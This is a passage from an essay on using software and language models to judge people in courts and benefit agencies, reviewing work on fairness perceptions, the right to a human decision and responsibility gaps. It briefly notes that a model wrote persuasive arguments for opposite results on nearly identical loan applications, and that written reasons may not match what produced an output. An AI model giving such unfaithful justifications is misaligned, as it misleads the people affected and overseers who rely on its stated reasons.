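The argument also applies to the people who choose the software, since the managers who buy a benefits system rarely claim benefits themselves. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the way elites escape automated treatment. For example, social media platforms have people review posts by a few select users and leave everyone else's to error-prone automated moderation. A rule that legislators and agency staff must go through the same software as everyone else would give them a reason to care about its mistakes, even if no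 human judged the cases.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that the ability of judge and judged to swap places is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends, and that AI judges might serve those ends in other ways. For instance, if the end is to stop judges from favouring their own class, an AI judge might serve it by not belonging to a class. But its owners do belong to one, and they may be harder to monitor than a judge.

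Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's follow-up article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), argues that being able to swap places makes mercy possible, and that mercy is both central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubts that the hope of mercy can support a right to a human judge. He points out that mercy is discretionary, so nobody is entitled to it, and that it has become rare even in criminal cases. But someone who buys a raffle ticket is entitled to be in the draw, though not to win. Similarly, a defendant could have a claim to a judge who is able to show mercy without having a claim to mercy itself.

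### Judging people as members of a group

Nora might also object that the agency saw her as just another person who misses appointments. Loomis said something similar about his COMPAS score. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls the ideal behind such complaints individual justice. It requires the decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, also thinks that predictive algorithms, which rely on facts about populations, are incompatible with the law's commitment to evaluating the individual carefully.

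But human judges generalise too, for example when they expect a man with a long record to offend again. Huq adds that machines need not be limited to group statistics while people get all the personal evidence. Software can take a hospital letter into account, and a tired official can judge someone by the group they belong to.

Taken literally, then, individual justice is impossible for people too. But starting with a generalisation is very different from being unable to give it up. An official can assume that most people who miss two appointments have no excuse, then drop the assumption on hearing about the stroke. A score can't be adjusted in this way if it has no input for a sick parent. A language model that reads Nora's letter might make the adjustment, so the objection is weaker against language models than against the risk tools that prompted it.

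Huq accepts that group statistics are worse evidence of what someone has done than of what they will do. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen 90% of the time. The laptop's owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past, looks at the screen and believes it is blue. If it was actually another colour, the owner was just unlucky, but there may be something wrong with the friend's eyesight. The friend's belief depends on the screen's actual colour, while the owner would have believed it was blue whatever it showed.

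Punishment and blame usually call for evidence like the friend's. Suppose the agency found that nine in ten people who miss two appointments have no good cause, and so stopped payments to everyone who missed two. It would be right nine times out of ten. But having a good excuse would not improve Nora's chances of keeping her payments, so the rule would give nobody a reason to make sure they had one.

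Huq thinks this matters less than it seems, because deterring people is the state's interest and not the individual's. He is probably right about deterrence, but Nora's own objection is that nothing she did or said could have changed the result.

### Having words for what happened

People can only give a judge their account of what happened to them if they can make sense of it themselves. In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, Milano and Prunkl worry that automated profiling can prevent this. They build on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when people can't understand an important part of their lives because their society lacks the concepts for it.

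Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, an American woman who suffered sexual harassment before anyone had named it. Wood came to understand her experience only after she talked to Lin Farley at Cornell University. Farley and the students in her seminar had been comparing their own experiences of unwanted advances, and these discussions led to the term "sexual harassment".

Milano and Prunkl divide this process into steps. Somebody has to form the concept, other people have to take it up, and then individuals have to recognise that it applies to them. Each step depends on people having somewhere to compare experiences. Profiling can take this away, because people cannot see the feeds, prices or job listings that others are shown. Milano and Prunkl call this epistemic fragmentation. One study found that setting a user's gender to female in Google's advertising settings led to fewer adverts for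 high-paying jobs. A woman looking at her own screen could not have known this, because she could not see the adverts men were getting.

In that case the concept of sex discrimination already existed, and the problem was knowing when to apply it. A plausible explanation can make this harder, because a rejected job applicant who believes it may stop asking questions. In other cases there may be no concept to apply, because some systems sort people into groups of similar users that don't match any familiar category such as age or religion. Someone who kept losing out because they were put in such a group would have no name for it and no obvious way to find the other members.

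Nora can say that she was caring for her father, and everyone knows what that means. But a person who loses a job because of an unnamed pattern in their browsing can only say that something seems wrong, which gives even a very attentive judge little to respond to.

Milano and Prunkl write mainly about personalised online services. Courts and benefit agencies are less isolating, because claimants meet in waiting rooms and share advisers. Human officials also send refusal letters privately, so fragmentation did not begin with software. Software also leaves records that outsiders can analyse. Researchers discovered the pattern in Google's adverts and found that an American healthcare algorithm gave black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. However, researchers can only test for a pattern they have thought of, whereas Farley's students found theirs by talking to one another.

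### Doubts about a right to a human decision

The importance of understanding might be a reason to give people a right to a human judge. European data protection law contains a limited version of this right. Huq considers the main arguments for it and finds that none supports a general right.

He doubts that requiring a human decision-maker would protect people's dignity. Most criminal defendants speak through a lawyer, which suggests that the law gives more weight to people choosing who represents them than to their taking part in person. A court's procedures can be as baffling as an algorithm to someone without legal training. Appearing before a human judge can also be humiliating, because a powerful stranger goes through people's failings in public and may take a dislike to them. Some people would surely rather describe their debts or a relative's illness to a machine. Others would find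 that cold, so this is a stronger argument against always requiring a human than for the view that machines are more respectful.

Huq also doubts that people need a human to hear their reasons. The best example against him is Catherine Taylor, whose background report confused her with another woman. She lost a job with the Red Cross. She was also refused housing assistance until, according to the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, "one conscientious human being" looked into the report. Huq accepts that her case is troubling, but thinks it obscures the drawbacks of giving everyone a right to human review. Human reviewers also overturn correct decisions, and the people who appeal may be those with the most money and education rather than the best cases.

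Huq has some evidence for this. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities also grew. Studies of probation officers found that predictions of reoffending became less accurate when officers overrode a risk tool. Huq would rather fix a faulty system for everyone than add a human check for whoever complains. He suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one.

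This argument is strong for predictions but much weaker for a case like Nora's, because whether she had good cause is not a forecast that anyone can later check. Huq also argues that new facts are often useless to a reviewer, since many legal rules list in advance everything that counts. That would be true if the agency stopped payments after two missed appointments with no exceptions. But "good cause" has no fixed list of reasons, so Nora needs someone to decide whether hers qualifies.

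Huq says that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, and he sees no reason to expect this to change in the foreseeable future. So although he rejects the general right, he would presumably leave Nora's case to a person. He based this limit on what machine-learning tools could do in 2020, when the relevant ones mostly made predictions from large sets of past cases. Nevada's plan would use a language model for the sort of open question he excluded.

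In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) is equally critical of the European right. He considers several motives for it, including accuracy and dignity, and concludes that it has served none of them. He wants the law to protect people's ability to act for themselves, and thinks that keeping a human in the process is no longer enough to do this. In Nora's case, such protection might mean a right to correct the summary of her letter and add evidence before the decision, whoever or whatever makes it.

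### Feeling heard

Whether people feel understood is a separate matter, which psychologists have mostly studied in medicine and emotional support. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found that people were less willing to use healthcare from an automated provider than from a human one. The main reason was what the researchers call uniqueness neglect, the worry that a machine would be less able to take account of a person's particular characteristics and circumstances. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more.

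The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the automated care as personalised, or when the machine only supported a human doctor's decision. Both results give reason to doubt that people's comfort with a system shows that it understands them, because an agency could call its software personalised without giving it any new information about Nora, or have an official sign decisions after barely reading them.

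*AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who the recipient thought had written it. People described something they were going through and received a reply. AI-generated replies made them feel more heard than replies written by people, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. Independent raters found that the AI's replies offered more emotional support, while human writers tended to go straight to practical advice.

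In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) found the same effect of labels across nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. AI had written the replies, but participants who were told that a person had written them rated them as more empathic and supportive. The gap came mostly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. This suggests that people are more willing to believe that a machine has followed their account than that it knows what they are going through.

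Better models are unlikely to close this gap just by writing better replies, since Rubin's participants reacted differently to AI-written replies depending on how they were labelled. The gap might close as people's habits change. *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may eventually give way to calls for AI decisions, and Huq expects that what seems dehumanising now may seem ordinary to the next generation.

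The effect of the label is more than prejudice. A person who receives a kind letter from an official, then learns that the official never read the letter they had sent, has good reason to feel less heard, even though the words are the same. They had taken the reply as evidence that somebody had paid attention, and that evidence was false. The agency could have a model write tactfully to Nora about her father's illness, but she would still need to ask whether her phone call had affected the decision.

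## How people respond to human and machine adjudicators

Whether Nora feels heard will probably affect how fair she thinks the agency's procedure is. Psychologists call this judgement perceived procedural fairness. It differs from how fair the procedure really is and from whether she likes the outcome.

One reason to study whether people see adjudicators as fair is that it may affect how they behave. The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* that people obey partly because they see the law as fair. A government that replaced judges with software might therefore save on salaries but lose some of the public's cooperation if people thought the software less fair. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments to test whether Americans see a machine judge as less fair than a human one.

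Earlier research on human decision-makers found that people care about having their say and getting reasons. Speaking up might change the result, but people often value the chance even when it has little influence, because it shows that the authority takes them seriously. It has this effect only if they feel that somebody has listened. Losers ask for reasons more often than winners do, and accept specific reasons more readily than vague ones.

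It was not obvious that any of this would carry over to machines. A hearing before software might seem pointless because software can't sympathise. But people apply social habits to computers even when they know the habits make no sense. For example, they rate a computer's performance more favourably when that same computer displays the questions.

### Three cases that John Smith loses

Both experiments used vignettes, which are short invented stories. Researchers write several versions that differ only in chosen details, give each participant one version at random, and compare the average ratings. Because assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the details that changed. The method lets researchers study reactions to a robot judge without building one, but participants are rating something that happens to a stranger and has no consequences for them.

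The first experiment, in September 2020, had 1,710 participants, whom the researchers chose to resemble the American population. Each participant read about John Smith, who is 25 and loses one of three cases:

- He buys a $2,500 camera online and says that a smudge on the lens discolours his photographs. The arbitrator refuses him a refund.
- Police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. He asks for bail because he is his family's only earner, but the court keeps him in jail until his trial.
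- He waves a gun during a bank robbery, and the teller, who has been ill, dies of a heart attack. He pleads guilty to manslaughter, which carries five to fifteen years, and gets fifteen.

The decision-maker was either a person or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. John either had a hearing or did not. In a hearing before an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and participants read that this let the algorithm evaluate his credibility and emotions. The reasoning was either interpretable, following a flowchart that John or anyone else could retrace, or too complex to describe in simple terms. Combining these three variables with the three cases produced 24 versions.

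Participants then said how far they agreed that the procedure was fair, from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.466 points lower than the person. A hearing raised the rating by 0.297 points and an interpretable decision by 0.305.

The kind of case made a bigger difference than any of these. A human arbitrator in the camera dispute received an average rating of about 3.6, while an algorithm that gave John the maximum prison sentence received about 4.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may think private arbitration is less fair than a public court. But the facts of the stories also differed, and participants may have thought a customer with a smudged lens more deserving than a bank robber.

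People might object more strongly to an algorithm when prison is at stake or when the decision calls for moral judgement. The gap was 0.35 points in the camera case and 0.56 in the sentencing case, but the difference between those gaps could easily have arisen by chance. With only about 550 people per case, the experiment could not rule out a considerably wider gap in sentencing.

### Whether a better procedure closes the gap

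The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and recruited 5,086 people, enough to test whether a hearing helps a human judge more than an algorithm. The algorithm lowered the rating by 0.578 points, a hearing raised it by 0.287 and an interpretable decision raised it by 0.295. An algorithm that offers both therefore ends up almost exactly level with a human judge who offers neither:

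−0.578 + 0.287 + 0.295 = +0.004

Adding the effects in this way gives a predicted rating for every version of the story, relative to that human judge.

| What John gets | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.578 |
| A hearing only | +0.287 | −0.291 |
| An interpretable decision only | +0.295 | −0.283 |
| Both | +0.582 | +0.004 |

The table assumes that a hearing and an interpretable decision each add as much for an algorithm as for a judge, and that having one does not make the other less valuable. In the experiment, a hearing added 0.355 for the judge and 0.226 for the algorithm, while an interpretable decision added 0.342 and 0.261. Both differences could be due to chance. Even if they are real, they hardly change the result. An algorithm offering neither would start about 0.47 points behind a judge offering neither, and adding both would raise it by about 0.49. Chen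 and colleagues also compared the two groups of participants directly and found no significant difference.

They call this approach algorithmic offsetting. It compares a good machine procedure with a poor human one, and going by the table, a judge who offered both would still be more than half a point ahead. The comparison is still realistic for many people, because plenty of officials decide from the file alone and a hearing before software might be cheap enough to offer to everybody. It would be less relevant to Eric Loomis, who already had a judge, a hearing and spoken reasons.

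The size of the hearing effect is also uncertain. About a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had a hearing, which would make the effect look smaller than it was among careful readers. But every version mentioned that some people get a hearing and some don't, so not getting one may have seemed more insulting than it would in a system where nobody expects a hearing.

### What people hold against the algorithm

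Participants in the bail experiment also judged how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, how well it understood John, and whether John felt he had a good chance to make his arguments. The researchers used these answers in a mediation analysis to estimate why people thought the algorithm less fair. For instance, if accuracy were the whole explanation, people who thought the judge and the algorithm equally accurate would also think them equally fair.

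| Belief about the decision-maker | Share of the fairness gap it explains |
|---|---|
| How often it decides correctly | 29.3% |
| Whether it considered all the relevant facts | 27.3% |
| Whether it understood John's perspective | 12.0% |
| Whether John felt he had a good chance to speak | 2.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that people mostly doubt the quality of the algorithm's work and worry less about its lack of human understanding. If so, the gap might shrink or even reverse as people learn that an algorithm makes fewer mistakes.

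This is weaker evidence than the fairness ratings, because the researchers assigned the decision-maker at random but could not assign people's beliefs. Someone who dislikes computers may mark the algorithm down on every question, which would make the accuracy and fairness ratings correlate even if neither belief affected the other. The analysis assumes no hidden influences of this kind. The researchers adjusted for trust in legal authorities but acknowledge that nobody can verify the assumption. Participants also rated fairness before they answered the other questions, so some may have decided that the procedure was unfair and then inferred that it was inaccurate.

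The 2.0 per cent means that a difference in how much of a say John seemed to have explains very little of why people preferred the judge. A hearing raised ratings for both decision-makers, so the figure is not evidence that people care little about having their say.

### Adding a person to the process

Most real systems leave the final decision to a person. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked 1,598 Americans about several ways of dividing the work between people and algorithms. The scenarios involved police deciding where to search people for weapons, schools choosing students, and officials placing refugees where they are likely to find work. Participants rated each procedure's fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7 without learning the outcome of any particular case.

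| Who decides | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A person who consults the algorithm and always does their own analysis | 5.20 | 5.2 |
| A person alone | 4.89 | 4.9 |
| A person who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.0 |
| An algorithm that nobody can override | 4.64 | 4.8 |

People thought it fairest for an official to use the algorithm and check its work. They also thought this the most accurate arrangement, which seems to explain much of why they thought it fairer. But accuracy did not explain why the algorithm on its own came last, since participants thought it less fair than a person working alone but saw no clear difference in accuracy between the two. This conflicts with the hope that proof of accuracy will make people see algorithms as equally fair. Neither result settles the matter, because the two studies used different decisions and samples, and Hermstrüwer and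 Langenbach recruited their participants, 63 per cent of whom were men, from an online marketplace.

The official who usually followed the algorithm scored about the same as one who did all the work unaided. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, in which 7,651 participants across two experiments evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Even minimal human review of the algorithm's recommendation eliminated the fairness gap. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among black liberals.

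This is convenient for institutions but rather worrying for everyone else. The public might consider Nevada's plan for five-minute reviews of a language model's recommendations almost as fair as having referees do all the work, but claimants would have much less reason to be satisfied.

### What a letter of reasons does

John's story described a flowchart, but participants never saw it. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed people the actual reasons for a decision. Their 4,250 German participants read letters rejecting a refugee's request to move to a centre near his sister, a mother's request for a place in a bilingual nursery, and a student's application to a master's course. An official had signed some of the letters, while others stated that the decision was fully automated.

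The letters also differed in how much they explained. In the nursery case, the barest version gave only the refusal. Another added that the authority allocates places under "the applicable regulations", which doesn't explain the refusal. A third stated the general criteria, such as the capacity of the nurseries. Two more applied the criteria to the mother's case. One said she might have got a place if she had considered nurseries further away, and the other said the ones she had chosen were full.

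Participants rated both the decision and the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised this average compared with the barest letter.

| What the letter added | Signed by an official | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| A mention of the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
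| The criteria and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The criteria and what caused the result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Reasons about the individual case helped the automated letters more than the signed ones. The signed letters led by close to 0.6 points when the letters gave no reasons, but by only about 0.2 when they gave individual ones. The gap nearly vanished in the student's case, while the signed letters kept a clear lead in the nursery case. But John's flowchart helped the algorithm no more than it helped the judge. A specific reason may reassure people that the automated decision was based on the applicant's own case, which they may already assume when an official signs the letter.

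These results are encouraging for anyone who wants institutions to give better reasons, but one reason for caution is that the sentence mentioning regulations raised the ratings without containing any information about the case. In the student's case, individual reasons in a signed letter scored no better than that sentence. Participants also could not check whether any of the reasons were true, so a lender that sent the applicant from district D a specific but misleading letter could expect much the same benefit as one that told the truth.

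Averaging the two ratings also hides whether the reasons made the procedure seem fairer or only the refusal. For example, learning that every nursery she chose is full makes the refusal itself easier for the mother to accept. The answers to the two questions were so closely related that participants may barely have distinguished between them.

Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people felt they understood an algorithm better when they merely believed they could get an explanation of it, even if they did not read one. The researchers attribute this to a feeling of empowerment, and warn that it can lead people to rely on an algorithm without good grounds. The effect depended partly on how useful people expected the explanation to be.

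The research was about consumers, who want to use an algorithm's recommendations, and someone who has just lost a benefit may be harder to reassure. But a similar effect could have helped the algorithm in John's story, since participants learned only that somebody could retrace its reasoning. The effect could also make a right to an explanation look more successful than it is. If an agency prints "you may request an explanation" on every letter, claimants may feel better informed even though hardly any of them ask.

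Explanations can reduce people's trust in automated decisions when they are too numerous, too long or too complicated, according to research cited by Henning and Langenbach. An institution that wants high trust ratings therefore has a reason to keep its explanations short and specific. This often helps the reader too, though a short explanation also makes it easier to leave things out.

### When people choose the machine

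In some experiments, people prefer a machine adjudicator to a human one. Locci and Massoni (2025) had people play a game for real money in groups of five. Four players each had 200 points, which they could keep or contribute to a common project. For each point contributed, the project returned half a point to every member of the group. Players who contributed less than 200 points were punished, and could choose whether the computer or the fifth player, who acted as judge, would punish them.

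In one version, the computer and the human judge had to follow the same published table, so a player who put in 100 points lost 95 either way. In another, the penalty could be mild or severe, so the same player would lose either 95 or 150 points. The computer picked between the two at random, while the human judge chose freely. In the last version, players did not know how large the penalty would be.

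Players who had broken the rule badly preferred the computer when they were uncertain how severe the penalty would be. They may have expected a person to be angry with them. The human judges were mostly reluctant to hand the decision to the computer, but did so more readily when they had no discretion over the penalty.

Players generally thought punishments from a human judge and from a computer equally fair, but they gave the human judge extra credit for choosing the milder penalty. The computer could impose the same mild penalty by chance, but then nobody had decided to spare them. The finding fits Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's argument that mercy has to come from a person, although it concerns how mercy feels to recipients, not whether anyone is owed it.

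People may choose one kind of decision-maker but approve more of another's decisions. *Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) describes a study in which participants chose whether a person or an algorithm should decide how to redistribute money. Over 60 per cent chose the algorithm, apparently not because they feared that a person would be biased. Yet participants viewed people's decisions more favourably. A study that asked only one of these questions would have found a clear preference, for algorithms or for people depending on the question.

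People may also credit machine punishments with qualities other than fairness, such as stronger deterrence. Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi, in *Perceptions of Justice*, asked about penalties for leaving dog mess on public roads and for lighting fires in dry areas. Overall, participants thought penalties from AI would deter people more than penalties from a human judge, but the difference was clear only for dog mess.

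### Why the results differ

The type of task seems to be part of the explanation. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a study in which public employees thought humans were fairer at complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithms were fairer at simpler ones. The computer in Locci and Massoni's game had a very simple task. It applied a published table of penalties and never had to weigh evidence or decide whether someone had a good excuse. The players' willingness to use it is therefore weak evidence about whether they would want software to judge Nora.

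The evidence on stakes is less consistent. The John Smith experiments found no clear sign that people minded an algorithm more when prison was at stake. In another study that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review, people judged algorithms to be fairer than humans when the consequences were severe. The effect of stakes is hard to isolate because they usually change along with other factors, such as the amount of evidence and whether the person did something wrong.

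Outcomes probably affect people's responses as well. John is always denied bail and the German letters are all refusals, so readers have a reason to look for faults in whoever decided. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did not reveal any outcome, and in their study the algorithm scored only 0.25 points lower than a person working alone. Other differences between the studies could explain the smaller gap, and testing whether the outcome matters would require a version in which John gets bail.

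People's responses also depend on who the human is, although most vignettes mention only "a judge" or "an official". In an experiment on traffic enforcement, black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local police force had few black officers. They were presumably thinking of how officers treat drivers like them, whereas many people who read about an unnamed judge can imagine a fair one.

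The most important difference may be that players face real consequences, which give them interests that a reader of vignettes does not have. A player who has kept most of his points wants to lose as little as possible. He may prefer the computer because he expects it to be indifferent to what he did, not because he thinks it is fairer. Someone reading about John has nothing at stake and can consider only what would be fair. A real defendant, like the player, has something to lose, and it is far more than a few euros. The vignettes cannot show what a person in that position would choose.

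### Since language models

The John Smith experiments took place before the public had used systems like ChatGPT. The algorithm in the experiments transcribes and evaluates what John says, but does not answer him. A language model could ask him what he meant, reply to his arguments and write out its reasons, which might change how people see a hearing before a machine.

Newer work suggests that people still see machines as less fair than humans when the machines decide alone. In an article published in July 2026, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues treat this gap as established and study how human review can remove it. Rubin and colleagues found that people valued sympathetic messages less when the messages were labelled as written by AI. The same might happen to a machine judge's decisions, even if they are well written.

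Surveys have produced similar results. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of 488 Germans about using generative AI for legal advice and for settling disputes. They also review earlier surveys, including one from 2025 in which Germans rated 71 possible uses of AI and saw deciding legal cases as high in risk and limited in benefit. Other representative surveys in Germany and the Netherlands found that people consider legal uses particularly risky.

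*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes. It reports that people tend to be more supportive of AI when they think it adds to what humans can do, and more sceptical when they think it replaces human judgement or threatens rights. This matches the experiments in which human review closed the gap. However, only 18 of the studies dealt with automated decision-making, and survey questions about risk do not measure how fairly people think a court treated someone.

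The gap therefore probably persists, but it is unclear whether it has narrowed. The best test would be to repeat the 2021 bail experiment with the same questions, then run a version in which participants argue their own case before a language model and lose. Even if ratings were higher, the model's persuasive writing might have made the procedure seem fairer without improving its decisions.

### What ratings can show about legitimacy

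A high fairness rating cannot show that a procedure is legitimate. Suppose Nora's agency gives her a hearing in front of software and then sends her a specific letter, but nothing she says affects the software's decision. The experiments suggest that people would rate this as fairer than an unexplained decision made from her file alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that institutions could use offsetting to deceive the public, for example through long hearings that never change the outcome or false explanations that serve only to placate people.

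People might eventually realize that such a hearing is a sham, and research on human authorities suggests that a chance to speak then loses its value. But a claimant who sees only her own hearing may never find out.

A low rating does not prove that a procedure is illegitimate either. The Germans who read an automated refusal rated it lower than an identical letter with a signature. They may have reasonably inferred that nobody had looked at the case, or they may just have disliked computers. Both reasons would produce the same rating, but only the first gives the applicant grounds for complaint.

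Even so, ratings matter because citizens are entitled to a say in how their courts work. Chen and colleagues suggest that a widespread belief that machine judges are unfair is itself some reason not to use them. Ratings can also be a sign that people may not accept a government's decisions, but the evidence is indirect because participants in the vignette experiments only gave opinions. The claim that people would disobey a machine judge depends on Tyler's research into human authorities.

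Because acceptance matters, some scholars advise governments to publish the reasons for a decision and the goals behind a system, rather than open the whole process to the public. Source code and training data would overwhelm most people with detail, and officials might stop asking basic questions if the public could watch every meeting. A short statement of reasons tells people what they need to know to object, and whom to hold responsible. Officials may also think harder about a decision if they know they will have to justify it.

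One objection is that officials can invent good reasons after they decide. Supporters reply that powerful people act more similarly in private and in public than most people imagine, and that even lobbyists behind closed doors have to offer serious arguments. That may be a fair reply about officials, but it offers little reassurance about software, because a language model can write a serious argument for either result, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the two nearly identical loan applications.

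The scholars who favour short public reasons would still let auditors and researchers inspect the system. Their proposal depends heavily on this access, because no one can find out whether the lender's letters were right without the lender's records. A survey of everyone who received the letters could only show that the recipients found them fair.

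## Who answers for a machine's judgement

A procedure can score well for fairness and still leave nobody accountable when it goes wrong. Institutions that use software usually promise that a person remains accountable for the result, as the American Arbitration Association does for its AI arbitrator. That promise means something only if the person can do what being accountable requires.

### The parts of accountability

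Political scientists complain that people use the word "accountability" for almost anything they like about a government. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compares it to a "dustbin filled with good intentions" and limits it to relations in which an actor must answer to a forum and may face consequences. Judge Horne's forum was a higher court, but a forum can also be a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist.

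Under this definition, publishing a model's code is not enough for accountability, because no particular forum has to examine it. Neither is consulting the public beforehand, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. The actor must also be under some obligation. Northpointe's offer to file a brief in *Loomis* was voluntary, so even if the court had accepted it, the company could have chosen what to say.

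Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, though they need not follow in every case. They can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as humiliation on television, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman usually can't punish anyone, but parliament can act on what the ombudsman finds.

Four candidates might answer for a decision made with software.

| Candidate | Explaining and justifying | Answering questions | Facing consequences |
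|---|---|---|---|
| The software | A language model can write reasons, but they may not match what produced the output | A language model can reply, while a risk score can't | Engineers can retrain or withdraw it, but it has nothing to lose |
| Its maker | Can explain the design, but not why an agency chose to use it | Only if a law or contract obliges it to | Can lose customers or pay damages |
| The agency that uses it | Can explain why it adopted the system and how it checks it | Courts, auditors and parliament can question it | Can have its decisions overturned and its leaders removed |
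| The official who reviews the output | Can explain the review, but often not the output | Can answer for what they checked | Can face discipline or dismissal |

The software is the weakest candidate. Retraining a faulty model achieves one purpose of a sanction, preventing a repeat. But Bovens points out that accountability also works in advance, because people behave differently when they expect to explain themselves. A risk score does not change because an audit is coming. Software might do better as part of the forum, by searching thousands of decisions for suspicious patterns, though somebody would still have to decide what the patterns meant and what should happen to the people responsible.

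The agency is the strongest candidate to answer for a machine's judgement, because it chose to use the system and can require the supplier's cooperation in the contract. If it signs a contract that lets the supplier keep everything secret, it has also chosen to be unable to answer some questions.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. People normally hold the operator responsible if a machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the fault lies with whoever made it. Matthias thinks that learning machines upset this arrangement:

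1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. What a learning machine does depends partly on what it learns in use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control it well enough.
3. Therefore, such machines will sometimes cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

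He adds that society can't realistically stop using these machines, so it will have to find a way to deal with the gap. One of his examples is an office-tower lift that adapts to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since delivery. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so the mistake wasn't a defect in the usual sense either.

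The second premise doesn't fit many of the systems that judge people. COMPAS's weights stay the same until Northpointe changes them. A language model doesn't usually learn from one case to the next either, but its makers can't predict how it will decide a particular case, so a version of the premise still holds for language models.

The obvious reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the machine. He anticipates this in his notes. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without warning customers of the dangers, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell.

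This is a different point, but it is often the more important one for people who are refused loans or benefits. A lender whose model keeps adjusting itself can foresee that the model will wrongly refuse some applicants, even if it can't foresee which ones or when. The lender also decides how often to test the model, whether applicants can reach a person and when to switch the model off. Whoever decides to install the lift needs to know its error rate, which Matthias dismisses because it guarantees nothing about a single ride. His claim that there is no alternative is also weak here, since courts and benefits agencies already employed people to do this work.

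The reply does not remove the gap entirely. A lender might test its model carefully, monitor it closely and correct every error it finds, and the model might still reject an applicant it should have accepted. Then perhaps nobody is to blame. But this can happen without machine learning, as Matthias himself accepts. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost.

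### Answering without being to blame

Matthias begins by distinguishing two things people can mean when they hold someone responsible. They may mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that others may rightly resent, censure or praise her. His argument is much stronger for the second meaning, because it is unfair to resent someone for what she couldn't control, though it can still be fair to ask her to explain it.

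Suppose a new director takes over a benefits agency and discovers that its software has been underpaying people for years. She didn't buy the software and doesn't deserve blame for the underpayments, but claimants can still expect her to find out what happened, explain it in public and pay them what they are owed. If she refuses, she deserves blame for refusing. Bovens's definition of accountability allows for this, because a forum can question an actor and then decide that she did nothing wrong.

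Somebody can be accountable for what a learning machine did even if nobody is to blame for it. An institution can assign the duty to answer for the machine before anything goes wrong, which it can't do with blame. It can also compensate people who were harmed without proving that anyone was at fault.

Answering for a decision may become a ritual. A minister can say "I take full responsibility" and carry on as before, which is unlikely to satisfy people who have lost their income. The director also needs records of who approved what, or she won't be able to explain what happened.

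### The official who checks the machine

Institutions often make whoever approves a machine's output answerable for it. Matthias thought this was no solution for a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, because if an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. But the machine could still be useful, since checking a diagnosis can take much less time than making one. Matthias does identify a real difficulty, though, because a thorough review uses up the time saved and a hasty one provides little protection. Nevada's plan for five-minute rulings is an example of this problem.

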